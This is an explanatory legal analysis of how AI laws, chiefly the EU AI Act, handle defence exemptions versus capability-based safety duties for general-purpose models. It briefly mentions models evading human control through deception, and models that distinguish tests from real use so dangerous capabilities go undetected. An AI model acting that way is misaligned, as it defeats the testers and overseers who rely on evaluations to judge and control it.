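# Military Exemptions by Purpose and Safety Duties by Capability for Dual-Use AI Models

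## General-purpose models, military use and two ways to set a rule's scope

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The term in European Union law is "general-purpose AI model". The same model can draft a letter, debug a program or sort intelligence reports, so its developer can sell it to both a hospital and an army. Governments that put safety duties on developers, such as testing a model or guarding it against theft, therefore have to decide whether those duties apply when the customer is an army. Some rules exempt AI supplied or used for defence or national security. Others base the duty on what the model can do, regardless of the customer. Much of the argument over AI law and defence is about which approach to choose or how to combine them.

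### Models, systems and deployment

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers build a general-purpose model in stages. They first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images or other data. During pre-training, a neural network processes that data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. By the end of training, the weights hold what the model has learned. In post-training, developers refine the model. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of data, and they may reward the answers they want and penalise the ones they don't. The model also learns to refuse dangerous requests at this stage.

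Building a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while post-training needs far less computing power than pre-training. A defence ministry that wants a capable model therefore has a reason to start from an existing one.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found that the line between a model and a system was often unclear. They propose a narrow definition of a model as its trained parameters (mostly weights) and its architecture, meaning the exact specification of the computations that use those parameters. An AI system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that ties the parts together. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system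 that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

Sun and colleagues then classify the usual components as part of either the model or the system. The system includes the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions to the model, and any database that the model consults while it answers. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that some kinds of fine-tuning produce, is part of the model. Filters that block harmful inputs or outputs are harder to classify because some are trained models themselves, but Sun and colleagues generally treat them as parts of the system.

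This sorting matters for safeguards, which restrict what users can get out of a model. Refusal training changes the weights, so every copy keeps it until someone trains it away. But copying the weights to another network doesn't copy the filters, usage monitoring or limits on who may log in, so the new operator has to rebuild these or do without them.

Deployment means putting a system into use. A developer can deploy a system internally, for its own staff, or externally, through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A developer can also release the weights for download. The same weights may therefore be used in many systems, each with several deployments that have different users and safeguards. A legal duty can apply at the level of the weights, the system or the deployment.

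### Dual use and capability evaluation

Writers on AI policy use "dual-use" in two senses that are easy to confuse. The older sense comes from trade law. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, dual-use items under EU export rules include software and technology that can serve both civil and military purposes. The other sense contrasts benefit with harm. Bengio and colleagues apply the term to science that can help in fields such as healthcare or energy but could also be misused, for instance to develop a biological weapon. An army's logistics assistant is dual-use in the trade-law sense but may not be dangerous, while a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen is dual-use in the other sense even if no army uses it.

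A capability evaluation tests for a dangerous ability by measuring what a model can do when testers make a serious effort to draw that ability out. They prompt the model carefully, give it tools such as a code interpreter and, where it matters, use a version without refusals. A model that declines to discuss pathogens may still have extensive knowledge of them, so it would be wrong to count the refusal as inability. Testers separately measure how hard it is for a user to get past the refusals and filters.

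Testers can measure a model's cybersecurity capabilities by giving it software with known flaws and counting how many it exploits. An uplift study compares people who attempt a task with the model's help against people who have, for example, only the internet. No such method is fully reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment.

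### The two rules

In its simplest form, a purpose-based exemption removes a duty when a model is used for defence. A capability-based obligation applies to whoever holds a model that can do a specified thing, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The duty might be to test the model, report the results to a public body, or protect the weights from theft.

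An official applying the exemption needs to know who is getting the system and what it will be used for. The capability rule instead requires a measurement of the model, or a proxy such as the amount of computing used to train it. A single law can contain both rules, in which case its wording determines which one prevails when both apply.

The exemption is meant to protect a state's control over its own defence. Secrets would stay with people who have clearance, commanders could use a tool without waiting for civilian approval, and the government would still decide when to use force, subject to international law. The capability rule is meant to protect everyone the model could harm, including people with no connection to the customer. If thieves copy the weights, or the system malfunctions and attacks the wrong network, the victims are harmed whether the buyer was an air force or a bank.

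### Model A and Model B

Suppose a company trains Model A and sells access to the public. A defence ministry wants to use it too, so the company copies the unchanged weights onto a classified network, where the ministry handles secret material away from the public internet. Later the company fine-tunes another copy on military data, partly so that it will stop refusing questions about weapons. A second company trains Model B from scratch for the ministry and never offers it to anyone else.

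| Version | Difference from the public Model A | If defence use ends the duty | If capability triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Model A | None | Duty applies | Duty applies if the model can do X |
| Classified copy of Model A | Same weights, different system around them | Duty lapses for this copy | Duty applies if the model can do X; the weights are the ones on public sale |
| Fine-tuned version of Model A | Different weights, different system | Duty lapses for this version | Duty applies if this version can do X, which may take a new test |
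| Model B | A separate model with no civilian version | Duty never arises | Duty applies if Model B can do X |

Real statutes qualify these simplified rules, but the exemption still has quite different effects on the three military versions. A civilian regulator may already know a good deal about the classified copy's weights, because the public Model A remained subject to the law. It knows nothing about Model B unless the ministry chooses to share information.

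The fine-tuned version is somewhere in between, and part of the difficulty is deciding whether it is still Model A. EU legislators accepted in the preamble to their AI law that fine-tuning can turn one general-purpose model into a new one, but they did not say there how much fine-tuning this takes. Sun and colleagues carefully define which changes are changes to the model, but they also leave open when a change is large enough to bring new duties.

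### How the two approaches entered the law

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made "dual-use foundation model" a legal term in the United States. The definition printed in the Federal Register (2023) covered models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (a method in which the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a network learns to predict the next word). A model also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and be usable in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it did, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

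The order gave three examples of such tasks:

- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation

Two features make this definition entirely about capability. It covered any model that could be "easily modified" to show the ability, so a developer could not avoid it by releasing a restricted version. It also covered models given to users with technical safeguards. The definition therefore depended on the model's underlying ability, which a thief with a copy of the weights would get, rather than on the released product. "Dual-use" here referred mainly to the potential for harm, regardless of whether the customer was civilian or military.

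It led mostly to reporting requirements. Companies developing such models, or intending to, had to keep the federal government informed about their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until officials could write proper technical conditions, a training-compute threshold determined which models were covered.

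The order is the best-known American attempt at a capability rule, but it also used purpose to treat defence separately. Officials were to write guidelines for red-teaming, with an exception for AI that forms a component of a national security system. To carry out another section of the order, Biden issued a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

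Use of these terms has varied. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms in a report that drew on the order. It also cautioned that AI researchers use "foundation model" more broadly, without the minimum number of parameters, and that not every foundation model shows dual-use capabilities.

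The term soon lost its legal force when President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A further order in the Federal Register (2025) directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the rescinded one. However, Executive Order 14409 of 2026 again treats advanced models as potential dual-use tools, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis for members of Congress. The order creates a category of "covered frontier models" for voluntary government oversight but does not require licensing.

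The European Union's 2024 AI Act combines rules for AI models with rules for AI systems. EU legislators were already working on a law about AI systems and their uses when the popularity of ChatGPT took them by surprise in 2023, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Under the legal definition given by the European Commission, a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the developer puts it on the market. The developer's duties start once the model is on the market, under the passage reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, and stricter rules cover models that pose "systemic risks". The Act exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption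 took shape in the last stages of the negotiations between the EU institutions, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog.

### The two claims

People who favour exemptions argue that civilian regulators have neither the competence nor the standing to govern defence. A civilian test for dangerous capabilities will flag a model that can find and exploit software flaws, but a military cyber unit would buy the model for that ability. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what adversaries can do, how the force plans to fight and which other controls surround the system. Most of this information is secret. A product regulator doesn't have it, and sharing it with one would create another place from which it could leak. Supporters of exemptions also argue that ministers answer to parliament and the voters for the armed forces, commanders answer to ministers, and the laws of war bind them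 all, whereas an official who delays a weapon system answers for none of the consequences if the country is attacked. EU legislators adopted part of this reasoning. In the passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, they base the exclusion on the EU treaty article that leaves national security to the member states, and they describe public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in military use.

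Opponents reply that exemptions leave the most dangerous capabilities unassessed. A model's capabilities depend on its weights and tools, so a defence contract does not reduce them. If anything, the military version is more worrying, since its buyers may want fewer refusals, more powerful tools and real-world targets. Outsiders can steal it, it can fail, and it may harm civilians who never knew it existed. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that the United States created its aviation regulator in response to a mid-air collision in 1956, and argue that with misaligned AI, reacting after a disaster may be too late. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, address uses that already exist. AI companies are working with armed forces to fine-tune commercial models on military data, while the policy debate has focused on weapons of mass destruction and on compute thresholds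 so high that, in the paper's view, Executive Order 14110 in effect exempted current military use from reporting. The debate has neglected surveillance and target selection, where an error can kill. Khlaaf and colleagues go well beyond a duty to test, concluding that it may be necessary to keep military AI, and personal data too, separate from commercial foundation models.

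## The European Union's exemption and the difference between systems and models

How much of a military AI product escapes assessment under the European Union's AI Act depends on the wording of the defence exemption in Article 2(3). The exemption names only AI systems, while a separate chapter of the Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Many people nonetheless take the exemption for a blanket exclusion. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the US defence department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and concluded that the parties to such a dispute in Europe would have no regulator to turn to. That seems right about how armed forces use AI, but it is less clearly right about the models themselves.

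### Article 2(3) and recital 24, clause by clause

Article 2(3), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), limits the Act in three ways. First, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law and must not affect the member states' competences over national security, whichever body a state entrusts with them. Second, it exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Third, it exempts systems that are not supplied in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for those purposes, such as an American intelligence system whose analysis goes to a European army.

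The words "where and in so far" allow the same system to be exempt for one use and covered for another. An army that runs a commercial translation tool on intercepted radio traffic is exempt for that use, but the vendor still has duties under the Act for the product it sells to everyone else. The army's use is exempt whether or not it alters the tool first, because the exemption applies "with or without modification".

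The exclusivity test depends on the word "exclusively", which is missing from the opening sentence of recital 24, the paragraph of the preamble that explains the exemption. On its own, that sentence would exempt any system with some military purpose. Legislators closed this gap later in the recital, so a system supplied for both defence and a civilian or police purpose falls under the Act, and its provider has to comply. The armed forces' use of that system for defence stays exempt.

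The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" gives a private contractor flying drones for an army the same exemption as the army. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* base the exclusion on the system's purpose or use, not on who operates it, so being a defence ministry is not enough to qualify.

A system that passes the test is exempt from the entire Act, including its bans. One ban covers systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. It does not apply to a military intelligence service that builds such a database solely for defence.

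The rule that brings a military system back under the Act appears only in recital 24. It applies when someone uses the system, even temporarily, for another purpose, such as humanitarian work, law enforcement or public security. A recital guides interpretation and cannot create a duty by itself, but most of this one follows from the article, since a system that police also use is no longer used exclusively for defence. The recital adds that the body putting the system to its new use should make it comply, unless it already does. A police force that borrows an army's face-matching system would therefore be responsible for the compliance of a system that it did not build and perhaps cannot inspect.

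Legislators based both the national security and defence parts of the exemption on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states. For national security, they also cited its operational needs and the national rules that apply to it. For defence, they also cited the special character of national and common EU defence policy, and the better fit of public international law. This last reason is persuasive for targeting decisions, because the laws of war contain detailed rules on whom an army may attack. They contain much less on how a company should test a model before selling it or protect its weights from theft. The stated reasons therefore support an exemption for systems in military use better than they would support one for the models inside them.

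### The missing word "models"

The model duties are in Articles 51 to 55. Some apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, and stricter ones apply if the model poses "systemic risk". Article 51 bases that classification on whether the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, with training compute as a proxy. According to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), the stricter duties in Article 55 require providers to assess and mitigate the risks of releasing the model, including the risk that it makes biological weapons easier to develop. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating systems by their risks and models by their capabilities.

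The military exemption in Article 2(3) covers "AI systems", while the same article's exemptions for scientific research and for testing and development before a product reaches the market cover "AI systems or AI models". Lawyers usually assume that a difference in wording within one article is deliberate. The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) also names only systems, and the Act deals with open-source models separately, through a narrower exception in the model chapter. Nobody reads Article 2(12) as exempting every open-source model from the model duties, so it would be odd to read Article 2(3) as exempting every military model.

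The wording could also be an oversight, though this is the weaker explanation. The European Commission's first draft had no rules for models, as *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recounts. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament proposed them later. "Systems" could therefore be left over from a draft that regulated only systems. But the negotiators settled the exemption in the last stages of the talks, with the model chapter in front of them, and they wrote "models" into neighbouring paragraphs.

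The model chapter does not cover specialised military models. A network that only classifies sonar echoes, for example, is not general enough, so the Act can apply to it only as part of a system, and systems used only for defence are exempt. Some dangerous civilian models may also fall outside the chapter for a similar reason. *The Case for ESM3* examines a biological model that could carry bioweapons risk and finds that the current rules do not seem to allow it to be classified as a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

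### Model A and Model B under the definitions

Whether the model duties apply depends on two definitions. The definition of a general-purpose AI model is based on the range of tasks a model can perform and excludes models still in research or prototyping. The public Model A and the ministry's Model B are both assumed to meet this definition.

The other definition is of "placing on the market", which means making a model available on the EU market for the first time. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act defines a second trigger, "putting into service", only for systems. It includes supplying a system directly to a user or for the supplier's own use. The duties for a model therefore depend on whether someone has placed it on the market.

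The developer of Model A placed it on the market when public access began in the EU, and the developer's duties began then. Copying the same weights to a classified network later does not end them. The system that the ministry runs around the weights is exempt, and the Commission has no authority over how officers use it, but the developer must still assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks. Whether those duties also cover the copy fine-tuned on military data depends on whether it is still Model A. If the changes are large enough to produce a new model, the copy is in the same position as Model B.

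The argument for covering Model B starts with the exemption's text, which does not mention models. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) points out that the Court of Justice of the EU has long interpreted security-based departures from EU law strictly. Selling a model to a ministry is a commercial supply, and the definition does not require a second customer. One of the Commission's examples of making a model available, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, is copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure, which is how a company would deliver Model B.

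The developer probably cannot defend itself by arguing that it supplied a finished system and never a bare model. According to the law firm Weil's guide *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a model can count as placed on the market through a system that contains it, even if the model is not distributed separately. It is less certain that this rule applies when the system is itself exempt, because legislators wrote it with ordinary commercial products in mind.

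A better argument against coverage relies on the first part of Article 2(3), which applies to the whole regulation, including its rules on models, and protects national security competences "in any event". If Commission officials could demand documentation on a model that a ministry had commissioned for secret work, or order changes to it, they would arguably be interfering with how the state protects itself. Exempting the ministry's system but regulating its most important component, the model, under another chapter would also defeat much of what the governments negotiated.

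The developer could also argue from the definition of systemic risk, though only against the stricter duties. Such a risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", and a model with a single customer on a closed network has almost no value chain. But the definition also counts foreseeable harm to public health or public security, and stolen weights could cause a lot of such harm.

The literal reading favours coverage of Model B, but the constitutional argument is serious enough that a cautious regulator might not enforce the duties. If the ministry trained Model B itself, the case for coverage would be much weaker, since a state body developing a tool for its own soldiers is not obviously engaged in commercial activity. Whether internal use can ever trigger the duties is also disputed for companies. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four routes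 by which the Act might cover models and systems that a developer uses only in-house, and tests them against the exemptions for research and pre-market development. Weil thinks internal use generally does not trigger the duties, as long as the model is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. An intelligence service's model could easily fail the second condition. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model escapes the Act because they never released it.

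A company that supplies Model B only to the American armed forces for use outside Europe has not placed it on the EU market, so the company does not need the exemption.

### Hard cases for the exclusivity test

Suppose a company sells an image-matching tool to both an army and a police force. Because the tool serves mixed purposes, the company must comply with the Act, and so must the police as users. The army's use stays exempt. Verfassungsblog predicts that such suppliers will have to develop at least two kinds of system, one compliant and one not, and questions whether systems built purely for national security will be profitable. If that is right, many armies will buy the compliant product, and the exemption will matter less than its critics fear.

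But the provider has a good deal of control over whether the Act covers a product. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A company can put the same weights into two products, describe one as exclusively military, and keep that one outside the Act as long as nobody uses it for anything else.

A missile manufacturer might use one tool to rank job applicants and a general chatbot for everyday work. The Act treats employment, including recruitment, as a high-risk area, and the exemption doesn't cover the ranking tool merely because the employer makes missiles. The Act also binds the chatbot's vendor, because it sells to the general public. When an engineer asks the chatbot to help plan a missile test, that use is probably exempt, although it's hard to imagine anyone sorting prompts this way, and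 the Act imposes few duties on people who use an ordinary office assistant. A recruitment tool inside the defence ministry is harder to classify. Hiring soldiers supports defence, but so do paying and feeding them, and if every such activity counted as a military purpose, limiting the exemption to systems used "exclusively" for military purposes would exclude very little.

The third case is a battlefield surveillance system that its maker later sells for border control. The European Commission gives border control as an example of high-risk use. By selling the system for that purpose, the maker becomes an ordinary provider, with duties that include risk management, record-keeping, data quality and human oversight. But in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that by the time of a civilian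 sale, regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected the data or what assumptions went into the design. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX adds that systems trained on military data may not meet civilian standards.

Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, replies in the same article that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice. This rightly corrects the idea that military AI has no rules, but it doesn't really answer Ajanovic. An army's acceptance tests can establish that a system reliably spots vehicles at night, but a border authority would still not know whose photographs the developer trained it on or how often it mistakes one traveller for another.

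Timing is also a problem because legislators in 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements for uses such as border control until 2 December 2027. A battlefield system that comes back under the Act before then is subject to the bans, some of which restrict live facial recognition by police in public places, but not yet to the high-risk requirements.

### National security in the Court of Justice

A government could try to avoid the Act altogether by calling border control a matter of national security. The Court of Justice has limited such claims, most importantly in two judgments of October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned British powers to make telecoms operators hand over communications data in bulk to the security and intelligence agencies. The British government argued that EU law did not apply because the powers served national security. The Court disagreed because the powers imposed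 obligations on private companies, which EU privacy law already governed. It held that EU law did not permit general and indiscriminate transfers of this kind.

In *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about French and Belgian rules that made operators retain customers' data, the Court took the same view of its jurisdiction but was more permissive about what governments could do. A state facing a serious threat to national security could order general retention for a limited period, subject to independent review. Verfassungsblog concludes from this judgment that the national security exception covers only purely governmental activity that involves no private actors.

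Article 2(3) departs from that principle by exempting private companies along with state bodies. Member states had tried to put almost the same clause into a proposed privacy regulation in 2021, before they secured it in the AI Act. According to a Verfassungsblog article, the clause arguably conflicts with the Court's case law, which takes precedence over the Act, so a future ruling could narrow it. That argument may go too far, because in the 2020 cases the Court was deciding how far existing EU rules applied. A limit on what governments can claim under the treaty does not oblige EU legislators to regulate everything that remains, so they were free to leave private defence suppliers out of a product law.

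The judgments are more useful in the argument about Model B. The developer cannot cite an exemption that names models, so it has to rely on the general protection of national security competences, a kind of claim the Court has read narrowly when private companies are involved. The comparison is imperfect because the operators in 2020 were compelled to act, while Model B's developer chose its customer. Still, a company's duty to test its own product seems quite different from purely governmental activity.

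The exemption covers national security but not public security, and the two are even harder to separate. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court defined national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests against activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. Verfassungsblog shows that EU law defines public security in much the same terms, referring to the functioning of institutions and the survival of the population. The Court distinguishes the two by the nature and seriousness of the threat. A national security threat is grave and either present or foreseeable, while public security also involves the general and permanent risk of disturbances and serious crime.

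That test is nearly useless to a company deciding, before a sale, which rules apply to its software, though it may work for a judge reviewing a particular emergency afterward. A tool for tracing the members of a terrorist cell serves national security while an attack looks likely, and may serve public security a year later when police use it to investigate ordinary fraud by the same network. Intelligence services and police also increasingly work together, so one installation can serve both purposes on the same day.

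Civil society groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology, heavily criticised the exemption. Verfassungsblog reports fears that authorities will stretch it to cover AI that interferes with human rights in fields such as border management, which the lack of a common definition among member states would make easier. The article also identifies a safeguard in EU data protection law, which has its own national security exception, but one that the Court's case law limits. An exempt AI system that relies on data first collected by, say, an internet provider must therefore still obey data protection rules. These rules protect the people whose data is used but do not require anyone to find out whether a model can help build a weapon.

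### Guidance and amendments up to 2026

The Commission has issued two sets of relevant guidelines. Neither is binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The guidelines on prohibited practices, from February 2025, tie the exclusion to purpose, and eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that they emphasize interpreting exclusions narrowly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) followed in July, shortly before the model duties took effect, and is the source of the example about copying a model onto a customer's infrastructure.

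Legislators have since had opportunities to add "models" to the exemption. The Commission's defence omnibus of June 2025, a package meant to speed up European rearmament, dealt mainly with permits, procurement and defence funding. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), of 8 July 2026, revised the AI Act directly. It changed paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and added a paragraph 13, on overlaps with product safety law. Paragraph 3 kept its 2024 wording, and none of the regulation's 47 recitals deals with defence. This is weak evidence that legislators are content with the gap, because they had set out to make the Act easier to implement and may have avoided a subject that is sensitive for governments. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that similar exemptions are common elsewhere.

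The 2026 regulation also refined the powers of the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the model rules. When one corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the Office generally supervises both. It can therefore examine the weights and the chatbot together for the public version of Model A, though it can examine only the model for the classified copy.

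The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could now ask Model B's developer for its risk assessment. If the developer refused and the Commission fined it, the developer could challenge the fine in the EU courts, which would have to decide whether an exemption for "AI systems" also covers the model inside one.

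## How other AI laws word their defence exemptions

Model B's position under EU law is uncertain because the AI Act regulates systems and models separately and its defence exemption names only systems. Most other laws don't divide AI in this way, so whether they exempt Model B depends on other wording. Drafting a defence exemption involves five choices: what it covers, how exclusive the defence purpose must be, who decides whether it applies, what brings an exempt system back under the law, and which duties apply despite the exemption. Governments have made quite different choices, and several have left one or two open.

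### What the exemption covers

South Korea's exemption uses the broadest term, "artificial intelligence". Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and Ko, Mok and Kim's *Global AI governance South Korea* calls it the world's second comprehensive AI law, after the EU's. Article 4 exempts artificial intelligence developed and used solely for national defence or national security, if a presidential decree specifies it. The term covers models as well as systems, which matters because the Act has duties of both kinds. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Article 32 requires safety measures for high-performance systems, Articles 33 to 35 deal with high-impact ones, and a single system can fall under both sets of rules. Article 32 is a capability rule, because the Act uses training compute to identify high performance. Neither Article 32 nor the rest of the Act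 applies to exempt products.

The version of Brazil's bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 exempts AI systems developed and used solely and exclusively for national defence. It has no such exemption for national security in general.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. It would have exempted any product, service or activity, whatever its purpose, that was under the direction or control of the defence minister, the head of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the chief of the signals intelligence agency. Payroll software under the defence minister's control would have been exempt, but a targeting tool that a company was developing at its own expense and hoped to sell to the army would not.

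Italy and Vietnam exempt activities. Article 6 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 (*Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) exempts activities that include researching, developing and using AI systems and models, but only when the armed forces carry them out for national defence, or when the intelligence services, the cybersecurity agency or the police carry them out for specified national security work. The list doesn't include private companies, so a contractor that trains a model for the army isn't clearly exempt. An exemption would gain it little, though, because under Article 3(5) the law adds no obligations to those already in the EU's AI Act.

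Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, regulates the research, development, provision, deployment and use of AI systems. It exempts activities "dedicated solely" to national defence, security and cipher (government cryptography). The quoted wording is from the translation in *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by VGP, the government's news portal.

US federal rules for government agencies and California's rules for developers take very different approaches to defence exemptions. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment and assess its effects, among other things. It does not apply to AI used as a component of a national security system, a category that federal law defines by function.

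California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is a capability-based law that leaves out a category of harm. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers developers of foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whoever their customers are. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

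- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition then excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". Legislators added this exclusion by amendment, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Although the law is based on capability, this exemption depends on who acts and whether they act lawfully, so it protects a federal health agency as much as the armed forces. In another respect it is much narrower than the other exemptions, because the model stays under the Act and only some of the harm is left out of the assessment.

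New York uses the same exclusion in its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also counts an organisation as a "person" only if it is nongovernmental, so a federal laboratory that trained its own model would not be a developer. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

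OMB's memorandum M-25-21 applies to agencies, and SB 53 to developers, but neither covers lawful military use. If the armed forces build a model into a weapon system, M-25-21 doesn't require them to test it, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to account for the harm that lawful use might cause.

Two international texts exclude military or defence matters as a whole subject. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, both limited to the non-military domain. Neither regulates anyone, so the limit only restricts what they may discuss. The panel can presumably study whether a general-purpose model finds software flaws, but not how an army should use one that does. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. This treaty excludes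 matters of national defence and has a separate, conditional exemption for national security.

### How exclusive the purpose must be

The South Korean, Brazilian and Vietnamese texts all use the word "solely", but they don't all apply it to the same thing. In South Korea and Brazil, both the development and the use must be solely for defence (or, in South Korea, national security). A commercial model that an army later adopts wasn't developed solely for defence, so the army's use of it may not be exempt even if no civilian ever uses that copy. The EU exempts the army's use whatever the system's history. Vietnam applies the word to each activity separately, so a company's civilian research doesn't count against its later work for the army.

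The Council of Europe convention has a much looser exemption. Article 3(2) exempts activities "related to" the protection of national security interests, which can include activities that also serve several other purposes. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption and notes that, according to the official explanatory report, it applies whatever type of entity carries out the activity. A private company that screens travellers for an intelligence service could therefore be exempt, even if it used the same system to catch people who overstay their visas.

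The EU exemption leaves it unclear whether hiring soldiers counts as a military purpose. The American definition of a national security system handles this case better. It includes systems used for intelligence work, for command and control of military forces or as part of a weapon, and systems critical to the direct fulfilment of military missions. But the last category excludes routine administrative applications such as payroll, logistics and personnel management, so an unclassified recruitment tool in the defence department would normally stay under M-25-21. However, a system that handles information classified in the interest of defence or foreign policy can qualify as a national security system whatever its function.

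### Who decides

South Korea's legislature let the government set and change the exemption's boundary by decree. In July 2026 the government revised the decree for the first time since the Act took effect, though the changes listed in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) concern matters such as public procurement and support for start-ups. A decree can be much more precise than a statute, and the government can correct it quickly if a new kind of product doesn't fit. But the ministries that want the exemption can also help write it. Canada's bill had a similar weakness, because regulations could have added the heads of other federal or provincial departments to the list of exempt officials.

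Under the Council of Europe convention, each state decides whether to apply the treaty to its national security activities. In the United States, the agency that operates a system identifies it as a national security system.

Article 1 of Vietnam's law does not name anyone to decide whether work is solely for defence. Providers classify their own systems by risk before putting them into use, so in practice a provider will probably also be the first to judge whether its work is exempt. A provider that thinks it is exempt has no reason to notify the science ministry, so the ministry might never learn that the exemption was in question.

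SB 53 also leaves the first judgement to the developer, and only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. In theory, a California court might have to rule on whether a military operation was legal to decide whether a company's risk assessment was complete. Federal agencies also have some say, because they help write their contracts with frontier developers, and the Act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of such a contract.

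### Re-entry and the duties that survive

Vietnam's National Assembly included an explicit re-entry rule in its October 2025 draft, *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), but the final law dropped it. Under Article 1(3) of the draft, if a system was developed or used for both exempt and civilian purposes, the law still covered its civilian functions and activities once they reached the market. Article 1 of the final law has no such rule. The omission may not matter for a new civilian sale, which is plainly not an activity dedicated solely to defence. It matters more for development done before the sale. If a company develops a surveillance tool for the army and later sells it to a city government, the development was exempt when it happened, and Article 1 doesn't require anyone to review it afterwards.

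The South Korean and Brazilian exemptions use the word "solely", so they end when civilian use begins. Under M-25-21, an agency that moves a tool from a national security system into ordinary administration must follow the memorandum again. Canada's exemption would have ended once the minister or agency head no longer had control. SB 53 has little need for a rule that brings a model back under the Act, because the model is always covered.

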